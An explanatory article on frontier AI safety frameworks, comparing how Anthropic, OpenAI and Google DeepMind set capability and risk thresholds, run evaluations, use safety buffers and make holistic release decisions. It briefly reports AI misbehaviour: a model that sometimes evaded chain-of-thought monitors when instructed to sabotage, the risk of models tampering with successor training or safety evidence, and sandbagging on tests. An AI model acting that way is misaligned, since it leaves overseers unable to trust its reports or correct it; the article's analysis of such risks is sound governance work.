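# Thresholds and Holistic Judgement in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

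## Safety frameworks and the decisions they govern

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for assessing and managing severe risks from its most capable AI models. The company uses the framework to decide whether to continue training a model, let its own staff use it, or release it to customers. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Companies began writing these documents voluntarily, but some laws now require them.

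The frameworks have different names but much the same design. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) identifies two components. A company states in advance the conditions under which a model would be too dangerous to develop or deploy without extra protection, and it commits to adding that protection or holding the model back if a model meets them. The conditions are usually levels of capability, which serve as a proxy for risk because a company can test a model's capabilities before release but can only estimate the risk it poses.

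The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill that became the state's law on frontier models, describes these models as "the largest and most powerful" AI systems. Because lawmakers need a measurable criterion, the law uses the amount of computation that goes into training and sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below this threshold, although a US government testing centre had found them far easier to hijack and to jailbreak (to talk out of their own restrictions) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Better training methods could also produce a more dangerous model from less computation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of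 reaching a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards do not already address, including some agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that only OpenAI's staff will ever use.

### The harms the frameworks cover

Safety frameworks cover only very severe harms. Anthropic (2023) wrote its first policy for "large-scale devastation", such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. OpenAI uses nearly the same figures. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no figures and defines catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. Other policies cover harms such as bad medical advice from a chatbot. OpenAI removed political persuasion from its framework in 2025 because persuasion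 did not fit the definition of severe harm.

Four dangers recur in safety frameworks. One worry is that a model could replace the scarce expertise needed to make biological and chemical weapons. Someone with an undergraduate science degree might get help that only a trained specialist can give now, and a well-funded team might design a new agent without any of the few hundred people currently able to do so. Another worry is that a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software without human direction, which would remove the shortage of skilled labour that now limits cyberattackers.

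Companies track automated AI research because it could cause harm indirectly. A model that could do the work of their researchers might speed up AI progress so much that the other dangers arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

Loss of control means that a model causes harm of its own accord, rather than through human misuse. Anthropic expects this to become possible first inside AI companies, where models that staff rely on heavily could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence the company uses to judge whether its models are safe. Tampering with that evidence would undermine every other part of a framework, since they all depend on it.

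Safety frameworks differ in the risks they cover. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, compared the published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that they most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Meta covers only cyber, chemical and biological threats. Google DeepMind also covers harmful manipulation. The table of thresholds in Anthropic's current policy does not include cyberattacks.

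A developer has to choose which dangers its framework covers before there is a model to test. OpenAI applies five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path to severe harm, a way to measure the capability, and harm on the scale the framework sets. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decides whether a danger meets all five through what it calls a holistic risk assessment, drawing on its own research and on outside experts.

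### From training to release

OpenAI describes its release process in enough detail to follow from start to finish. The company's GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, went through most of the steps.

The first restrictions on the model apply long before customers see it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the process into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, engineers keep the model in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment. Before staff use it, engineers test its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), internal use of Astra could not begin until this test was complete.

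A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, or something that is a step towards it. For biological weapons, OpenAI's evaluators give the model problems from five stages of making and using a weapon, from the initial idea to releasing the agent. One skill they test is troubleshooting a laboratory process. They use a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best software tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

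Every model the framework covers goes through a set of automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI sets beforehand and that suggests a dangerous level *may* have been reached. The tests measure proxies, so a high score on virology questions is some evidence that the model could help a novice make a weapon, but much weaker evidence than watching a novice make one with its help.

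Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group must decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, and the test scores alone do not determine the answer. The framework calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including evidence about how reliable the tests are. The group can decide either way or ask for a "deep dive", which means slower work such as laboratory studies, assessment by outside evaluators, or red-teaming, in which specialists try to bring out dangerous behaviour.

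With Astra, this stage lasted about three and a half weeks. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on test results and expert assessments together, it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in its framework. On September 1, after more evaluations, it published its determination, the formal decision that the model had reached that level, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Between those dates, OpenAI had to decide how to treat a model that it had not yet shown to be at the Critical level but could not rule out. It chose to be cautious and began to monitor all use of Astra with tools. On August 18, it still had a significant number of workloads on hold until they met a stricter security standard, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*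 (2026).

If the model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI staff turn to safeguards, the measures that lower the risk. To prevent misuse, OpenAI can train the model to refuse harmful requests and resist jailbreaks, monitor for such requests and ban the accounts behind them, or limit access to vetted users. It can also guard against misbehavior by the model itself by restricting the systems the model can reach and monitoring its actions. Security controls protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy without these restrictions. Staff identify how the harm could happen, match safeguards to each pathway, set a standard that each safeguard must meet, and write a Safeguards Report that includes an estimate of the remaining risk. The framework requires all this before release for models at the High level, and also requires safeguards during development for models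 at the Critical level.

The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which no test can determine by itself. A red team can report how long it took to get past a filter, but whether that is long enough depends on who the attackers are, how hard they will try and what the other layers of protection would catch. The group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose, which OpenAI has to infer from public evidence.

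Astra shows how evidence about a model's safety can conflict. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, it drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it was also better at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and it could sometimes evade the monitors when researchers instructed it to carry out certain acts of sabotage. A model that misbehaves less often but hides it better could be safer or more dangerous than its predecessor, and there is no set formula for weighing one finding against the other. OpenAI judged Astra better aligned overall, said it took the trend in monitoring seriously, and released the model.

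Under OpenAI's framework, the group only makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. The leadership can also decide without the group's participation. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board itself can reverse it. By this stage the question is whether the remaining risk is worth taking, and better measurement of the model would not settle that.

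When a company releases a model, it publishes a system card describing the model's tests and safeguards. Outsiders learn about the process mainly from this document, which they see after the company has decided to release the model. OpenAI may redact or summarize parts of its system cards to protect intellectual property or safety.

Other companies arrange the steps differently, but somebody still has to make a decision informed by the tests. Anthropic publishes system cards with its models but puts its overall assessment in a separate Risk Report every three to six months. Internal experts draft it, colleagues look for weaknesses in the argument, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the "ultimate determination". Google DeepMind (2025) describes a process that includes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability".

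### Who has a framework

METR proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic adopted the first one on September 19 of that year, and OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of its framework on December 18. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records that these three frameworks were already in place when sixteen companies promised to write similar ones at the AI Seoul Summit that month. Four more companies joined later. According to Pistillo, seventeen developers in China made comparable voluntary commitments.

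By December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with a published framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names Mistral AI, Zhipu AI, Minimax, 01.AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute as companies that had signed up at Seoul or afterwards but had not published one. All twelve published frameworks describe safeguards for deployment, nine set capability thresholds, and eight include conditions under which the company would halt development.

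The documents change often, so a claim about what "the framework" requires needs a date.

| Company | Framework | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | 3.4 (July 2026) |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | 2 (April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | 3.1 (April 2026) |

METR's *Published company policies* shows nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has gone longer without an update, but it may change soon. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was still working on a way to codify its newer practices. OpenAI has also published a second document, the Frontier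 Governance Framework, to show how it meets legal requirements, with the Preparedness Framework remaining the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

### A rule or a weighing

Critics of the early frameworks mostly wanted them to be more precise. Pistillo reports one complaint, that reasonable observers could disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon meant in OpenAI's first version. The British government's technology department had recommended thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. A company that adopts such a threshold commits itself before it knows what it will have to give up to comply.

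Practice has moved towards judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it could rule out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for automated AI research only through assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

A company can decide whether to go ahead with a model by following a rule fixed in advance, or by having people weigh all the evidence once they have it. The people who write a rule have not seen the model it will apply to, so they may set the threshold in the wrong place. Weighing the evidence lets people take account of what they find, but they can also talk themselves into the answer they want, so it matters who does the weighing and whether anyone outside the company can check it.

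## What a threshold is and what it is for

A threshold in a safety framework is a limit that a company sets before it has a particular model to judge, together with a promise to act if a model crosses it. In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, sorts thresholds by what they limit. Some limit compute, as California's law does. Compute is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, so the Forum recommends compute thresholds at most as a first filter. The other kinds limit what a model can do, how much harm it is likely to cause, or which disasters it would make possible.

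### One danger, three thresholds

Suppose a company worries that its next model could help someone make a biological weapon. It could turn that worry into any of these rules:

- Capability threshold: the company must act if the model can give someone with an undergraduate science degree enough help to produce and release a known pathogen.
- Risk threshold: the company must act if releasing the model would raise the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people by more than 1 in 10,000.
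- Outcome threshold: the company must act if the model would let a small group without specialist training release a known pathogen in a city, when the group could not have done so with other tools.

The capability threshold concerns the model alone. A company can study it by giving novices the model and watching how far they get.

The risk threshold takes much more information to apply. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk by the likelihood and severity of harm, which depend on the model's abilities but also on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are, and how well prepared society is. For example, suppose that ten groups try to make a weapon each year, that each has a 0.1% chance of success without the model, and that the company will accept at most 0.005 extra attacks a year, or one every two centuries. The model may then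 raise each group's chance to at most 0.15%. If only one group tries each year, the model may raise its chance to 0.6%. A model that raises the chance to 0.3% would be over the limit in the first case and well under it in the second, and the company could not find out which case it is in by testing the model.

For an outcome threshold, a company describes a result it will not tolerate and the scenarios that lead to it, then tests whether the model would uniquely enable one of them. Meta uses this approach. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), Meta rates a model as moderate, high or critical risk for the specific kind of release it is considering, so a model that is acceptable on the company's own servers might not be acceptable as a free download. With this kind of threshold, a company has to consider attackers and circumstances,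 but it does not have to quantify how often anyone would attempt an attack.

The name a company gives a threshold does not always show what kind of threshold it is. OpenAI's first framework called its thresholds "risk thresholds", but Koessler and colleagues count them as capability thresholds because the thresholds described what a model could do and did not specify the likelihood or severity of harm.

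### The ability and the test score

A capability threshold describes an ability that evaluators cannot observe directly, so they test the model instead. A good score is only indirect evidence that the model could help a novice in a real laboratory. A bad score can also mislead, because the model might still be useful in a way the test's writers did not think of.

Anthropic's threshold for helping novices with weapons shows how much a threshold can differ from the tests used to check it. Version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, compares what attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. The attackers have funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that this comparison is "hard to make in practice". A company that releases a new model every few months cannot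 run a year-long trial before each one, so it has to use quicker tests that should give a warning before a model reaches the threshold.

OpenAI's "indicative thresholds" are lines of this second sort, set on test scores. OpenAI wants its tests to flag most of the models that have reached the capability threshold (high recall), and it wants most of the models they flag to have reached it (high precision). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls the equivalent an "alert threshold", which can rest on expert assessments as well as scores.

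Separating the ability from the score lets a company replace an outdated test without moving the threshold. Anthropic gave a similar reason in October 2024, when it stopped specifying its tests in advance. Its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one, and fixed tests might miss new risks or set off alarms too early. Since then, staff have had to argue that a model is sufficiently far from the threshold, which is much harder for an outsider to check than a score against a published number.

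### The if-then rule

Writing for the Carnegie Endowment in December 2024, Holden Karnofsky described an if-then commitment as a company's promise to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay the model if the company needs more time to prepare them.

In symbols, let c be the model's true level of some dangerous capability, T the threshold, and S the safeguards that go with it. The rule is:

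*If c ≥ T, the company may deploy the model only with S in place.*

For some thresholds, the rule also covers further training. An equivalent way to state the rule is that a company without S may deploy a model only if c < T. This version is more useful in practice, because a company usually has to decide before it has built the stronger safeguards and wants to know whether it needs them.

Nobody can observe c directly, so a working rule must also cover unclear evidence. A company could apply S only when the evidence shows that c ≥ T, or it could apply S unless the evidence shows that c < T. The second rule is much stricter because it also applies S to every model whose level is in doubt. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework used the stricter rule. If staff could not make the case that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold, the company would "act as though the model has surpassed" it.

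To make that case, staff had to:

1. identify the most likely and serious ways in which someone could misuse the model;
2. run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills;
3. show that they had tried as hard to bring out those skills as a realistic attacker would, using a version of the model without its safety training;
4. forecast informally whether more training or better technique would change the results before the next round of tests.

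If they failed, Anthropic would move to the next level of safeguards and check that the model had not also reached the threshold above that one. If the safeguards were not ready, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. Failing that, it would withdraw the model from customers or, if the concern was theft, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model with comparable or greater capabilities until its security was good enough. Anthropic expected to need these stronger steps rarely.

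The "then" half of the rule also contains a threshold. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers first ask whether a model has a capability that could enable extreme harm and, if it does, whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. Companies have mostly defined this second threshold in words rather than numbers. Anthropic wanted tests showing that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently, but it did not say how many hours the testers should spend or what result would count as a failure. A company can therefore follow the if-then rule exactly and still have to make many of the decisions itself.

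### Thresholds in current and recent frameworks

The table compares biological thresholds from three companies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones (CBRN), while OpenAI groups them with chemical weapons only. Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2.

| Framework | Level | Ability | What the company must then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | CBRN-3 | "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use such weapons | Protect against misuse, and against theft of the weights by attackers other than states |
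| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | CBRN-4 | "substantially uplift" the weapons development of a moderately resourced state | Meet a higher standard, which Anthropic had yet to define |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | High | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices creating known threats | Put security controls in place, and safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Critical | Enable an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or make a biological threat without human intervention | Halt development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |
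| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | CBRN uplift level 1 | Help actors with low to medium resources, causing "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Secure the weights adequately, and judge the remaining risk acceptable with the help of a safety case |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower levels describe nearly the same situation. Counterfactual assistance is help that someone could not have got otherwise, so each company has to choose a baseline. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with the online resources available in 2023, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI.

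Fixed baselines like these have an advantage over comparing each model with other models on the market. If developers only compared models with each other, several models could each add a small risk that looks acceptable, and the total could become large. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep".

Google DeepMind's wording is different in kind because it refers to additional expected harm at severe scale, so an evaluator has to consider who would use the model and how often they would succeed. The threshold is called a capability threshold, but applying it requires some of the information that a risk threshold would, and it has no number attached. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a lower "Tracked Capability Level" for help that creates a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". The framework does not define the boundary between significant and severe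 numerically either.

The companies found it harder to set thresholds for cyberattacks. OpenAI set its Critical level at a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal. Anthropic's version 2.2 had no cyber threshold. It listed cyberattacks as a danger to keep assessing, because the right threshold was unclear and the same abilities might help defenders. Numbers appear mainly in the thresholds for automated AI research. For example, OpenAI's Critical level for such research includes making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

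### Starting from the acceptable risk

Koessler and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they refer to the harm itself. A company using capability thresholds may limit a capability that turns out to be harmless. It may also unknowingly accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons, because it has no common unit for comparing them. With a risk threshold, it could measure both in expected deaths or economic damage. It would also decide how much risk is too much before anyone has an estimate to defend.

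Other industries routinely set numerical risk thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a plant's annual risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

The estimate is hard to produce. AI developers have few past accidents to learn from, so they depend on models of how harm could happen and on expert opinion. The information they need is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about would-be attackers. Companies have a reason to estimate low, and Koessler and colleagues warn that the uncertainty lets them do so "with an added veneer of plausibility". One remedy they suggest is to break the path to a biological weapon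 into stages and ask different assessors about each, so that no assessor estimates the final figure.

Someone also has to choose the acceptable level, and the limits used in other fields vary too widely to provide an answer. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found limits ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year across industries and countries. The time period also matters, because a limit on harm within twelve months would not cover harm from a weapon that takes several years to develop.

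Koessler and colleagues therefore propose using both risk and capability thresholds. The company or, preferably, a regulator first sets a limit on risk. Analysts then map how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and work out at what level of ability the risk would exceed the limit and which safeguards would bring it back down. That level of ability becomes the capability threshold, and the company bases its decisions about the model mainly on it. A high risk estimate might still oblige the company to notify its board or run more tests, which would help if the capability threshold were in the wrong place. But they do not want risk estimates alone to determine decisions about a model until the estimates become more reliable.

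This seems sensible to the extent that analysts can do the hardest estimation early, when no release depends on the answer. But the uncertainty remains. In the invented example above, a tenfold error in the estimated number of groups trying to build a weapon causes a tenfold error in how much help the model may give each of them, and anyone who later tests a model against the resulting capability threshold will rely on that error without noticing it.

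*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from the organisation SaferAI, goes further by proposing that developers state a risk tolerance and derive two kinds of measurable trigger from it. A "key risk indicator" is usually a score on a test of the model. A "key control indicator" measures how well the safeguards work, for example by counting the conversations with jailbroken models that the company finds in a month. For a given tolerance, each level of the risk indicator requires a minimum level of the control indicator. If the company cannot reach that minimum, it must pause development.

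Their example, which they call fictional, uses Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. If a model solves 60% of the tasks, the company must protect the model's weights to a specified security level to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. To find real figures that link the score to risk outside the test, they would ask a panel of experts which tasks a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by, say, ten percentage points.

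Campos and colleagues admit that making such links is still difficult. The 60% would come from expert opinion, so the proposal would still rely on judgement. But outsiders could see the tolerance, the reasoning and the trigger, and dispute any of them. Campos and colleagues argue that developers currently set a risk tolerance implicitly when they choose their safeguards, and that most people outside the company cannot work out what it is.

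### Noisy scores and safety buffers

Even when a threshold is well chosen, measurement error can make it hard to tell whether a model has reached it. Suppose a test score equals a model's true ability plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The threshold is a true ability of 80, and the company applies safeguards to any model that scores 80 or more.

If the threshold is 80 and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5, a model whose true level is 85 will score below the threshold 16% of the time. A model whose true level is 78 will score above it 34% of the time, because an error of just over 2 points is enough.

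The company could decide to act at 75 instead. The five points between that score and the threshold it cares about are a safety buffer.

| Rule | Model at 85: chance of missing it | Model at 78: chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Act at 80 | 16% | 34% |
| Act at 75 | 2% | 73% |
| Act at 80 on the average of four independent tests | 2% | 21% |

The buffer cuts the misses to 2% but more than doubles the false alarms. A false alarm means paying for safeguards that the model does not need and perhaps refusing to help legitimate biologists. If the company expects equal numbers of these two models, the buffer is worth having as long as a miss is at least about three times as bad as a false alarm. A miss that could lead to thousands of deaths seems easily that bad, and would justify a much wider buffer than five points. But the wider the buffer, the more often the company will treat harmless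 models as dangerous, and the harder it may be to keep doing so.

Better measurement is the only way to reduce both mistakes at once, as the last row shows. But averaging reduces only random error. If the evaluators consistently fail to bring out the model's full abilities and its score is five points too low every time, the model at 85 will score around 80 on average. A company that acts at 80 will then miss it half the time on a single test, and repeating the test in the same way won't help.

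Buffers also have to allow for progress between tests. If a model is at 76 today and will gain four points before its next test, reaching the threshold of 80, the company needs to catch it now. To have only a 2% chance of missing it, the company would have to act at a score of 66, which is two standard deviations below the model's present level and fourteen points below the threshold.

Anthropic's first policy set its buffer in "effective compute", which combines the computation used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. A model had to be far enough below the threshold that a sixfold increase in effective compute would not take it over. Version 2.2 had no fixed buffer, but Anthropic would run a full set of tests after a fourfold increase, or after six months of other improvements. Google DeepMind designs its alert thresholds to catch a model that might reach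 a critical level before the next assessment, and it may test more often if progress speeds up. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google DeepMind judges that it is still far from the critical level, the company may change the threshold. That is a reasonable response to a false alarm, but it means the people who receive the warning can also reset it.

### The case for deciding in advance

A company with a finished model and customers waiting has a strong incentive to conclude that the risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and argue that setting a limit beforehand can prevent some of it, because nobody yet knows which model the limit will delay. A limit set beforehand is also easier to agree on. Karnofsky argued in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that people who disagree about whether major risks are imminent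 can still agree on what a company should do if a model turns out to have a certain capability.

Thresholds also make safety work more predictable. Some safeguards take a long time to build, and a company that knows what it will need can start early. Anthropic expected its stronger security standard to require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related areas, which would have been hard to arrange just before a release. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a clear trigger also keeps companies from investing in safeguards too soon. Regulators and other developers can also plan around a published threshold.

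The third advantage is that people can see when a company has broken its own rule. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and published Anthropic's list of four places where it had fallen short:

- It finished its most recent tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy specified for testing autonomy without amending the policy, which on one reading it had to do.
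- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best from a model, such as letting it reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the risk from these lapses as minimal. Staff had used the three extra days to improve the tests, and the replacement tasks gave a more accurate picture than the placeholders. The company concluded that it needed more flexible policies and a better way to track its compliance with them.

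The late tests probably did no harm, which makes them a good illustration of what a threshold does. The policy set a limit of three months, so anyone could see that an interval of three months and three days was too long, and Anthropic had to account for it. If the policy had only promised tests "at reasonable intervals", Anthropic would have had nothing to report.

The buffer matters more, and the announcement does not mention it. According to Anthropic's fuller list, its techniques could not confidently predict how much a model would improve with scale, so staff relied on observation and rough forecasts. The company had promised a safety margin that it did not know how to measure. The missing techniques make this worse, because testing without them would tend to lower scores, and a buffer is supposed to protect against that kind of error. Anthropic thought the risk of substantially underestimating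 its models was low.

Anthropic responded with a new policy that extended the interval between tests to six months and replaced the sixfold buffer with a general requirement to forecast informally. Both changes can be defended, since frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests and nobody could verify the buffer. But they made future breaches harder to spot. Anthropic and other companies have since rewritten more important parts of their frameworks.

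### How companies chose the lines

The main objection to this is that the companies set the thresholds using judgement they have barely explained. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to its threshold for novices that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". It kept a list of the specific weapons-related capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, but treated the list as sensitive and planned to share it only with bodies such as government AI safety institutes. There may be good security reasons for this, but most readers of the policy cannot tell where the threshold is or why Anthropic set it there.

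OpenAI defines its threshold levels through the same holistic process it uses to choose which dangers to track. Google DeepMind explains its method in a little more detail. It identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets the critical level at the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow one. Its framework does not show how it got from those paths to the wording of any particular level. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that was, which left it unclear whether the thresholds kept risk at an acceptable level.

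One of Anthropic's early thresholds gives some support to the critics, because it was not a measured boundary between safe and dangerous. The 2023 policy called for stronger safeguards if a model became able to copy itself and survive on its own to a certain degree. Anthropic later explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. By October 2024 it believed that the level of capability it had chosen did not call for those safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint. Reaching the checkpoint would prompt more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but would no longer automatically require them.

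Defenders of thresholds can reply that a threshold set by judgement can still be useful. Somebody also had to choose aviation's one-in-a-billion limit. People can more easily be honest about a limit if they choose it before they know which model it will affect, and a company that has published even a rough threshold has to explain any change to it. This is a good argument for thresholds as commitments, but it gives less reason to believe that a model just below the threshold is safe. Showing that would take the explicit reasoning about risk that Koessler and colleagues and Campos and colleagues ask for. Both groups also think that regulators, rather than companies, should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable.

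## What holistic assessment is and where judgement enters

In a holistic assessment, people weigh a model's capabilities, the threats it could add to, the safeguards around it and any other evidence together, and no single result decides the matter. The phrase can refer to at least four different judgements:

- whether a model has crossed a threshold, when the evidence is mixed;
- how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place (the residual risk);
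- whether the model's benefits justify that risk;
- how much the model adds to the risk that other developers' models already pose (the marginal risk).

### Four judgements about one model

Suppose a model scores far above its developer's alarm level on written virology questions. In a laboratory trial, though, novices who used the model did only slightly better than novices with a search engine. The trial had few participants, who had little time to learn to use the model well. The developer's biologists give more weight to the written test and conclude that the model has probably crossed the threshold for helping novices make a weapon.

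The company adds filters and monitoring. Its experts estimate that the model would raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people by 1 in 1,000 without these safeguards and by 1 in 20,000 with them. The company's limit is an increase of 1 in 10,000, so it considers the residual risk acceptable.

But the company already sells an older model that does nearly everything its customers want. The new one would save customers a little time, and the executives decide not to release it because they do not think this is worth even a 1-in-20,000 chance of a mass killing.

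Then somebody points out that a rival has released a free model with similar biological capabilities and no filters. Most people who would misuse the new model could use the rival's instead, so releasing it might add only 1 in 200,000 to the yearly chance of an attack. If the executives weigh the benefits against this figure, they may well change their minds.

The company would hold back the same model after one comparison and release it after another, so anyone reading its safety documents would need to know which comparison it made.

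The four judgements also call for different knowledge. In principle, better tests could settle whether the model has crossed the threshold. To estimate the residual risk, the experts have to forecast what attackers will do. The marginal risk depends on what competitors have released and on whether their models will stay available. Whether the benefits justify the risk is partly a question of values, on which a virologist has no special authority.

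### Test results as indications

OpenAI's framework uses "holistic" mostly for choosing which dangers to track and where to set the thresholds, but also for the Safety Advisory Group's judgement about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Test scores inform that judgement but do not determine it. The group may clear a model whose scores all stay below the indicative thresholds, but the framework does not describe a case in which the group clears a model immediately after a higher score.

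OpenAI also starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, which makes the formal decision less urgent. If a model might be sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), the framework recommends either testing in a way that overcomes this or making a conservative upper estimate of what the model can do.

The group later judges whether the safeguards leave an acceptable level of residual risk. The framework's list of what a Safeguards Report should contain does not include benefits. Marginal risk can become relevant if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, but only if it has rigorously confirmed what happened, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announces the change, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

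Google DeepMind uses "holistic" for its whole process, from identifying risks and analysing capabilities to deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Its critical level for weapons refers to expected harm, so its evaluators have to think about attackers both when they decide whether a model has reached that level and when they decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Anthropic's "strong argument"

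Anthropic's earlier policies tied each threshold to an AI Safety Level (ASL), a set of safeguards the company had to have in place once a model crossed the threshold. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, keeps the thresholds but no longer fixes the safeguards for future models in advance, because Anthropic had found a specific list of controls "overly rigid". The policy now describes what a developer should be able to argue about its systems and which attackers the argument has to cover. The current version, 3.4, has four thresholds.

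| Threshold | What a developer should make a strong argument for |
|---|---|
| The model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights |
| The model can replace the scarce specialists needed to develop novel weapons of this kind | The same, for better-funded and better-staffed attackers |
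| People rely heavily on the model and give it enough access that it could plausibly carry out serious sabotage | The model will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe |
| The model can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams | Neither users backed by leading states nor company insiders will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and the model is unlikely to cause one by itself |

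Anthropic names measures that each argument will probably need, but a developer could make its case in another way. The argument about sabotage can start out simple, based mostly on what the models cannot do. As it becomes harder to show that the models lack these abilities, the developer would add monitoring, limits on what the models can access, and evidence that they do not tend to deceive people.

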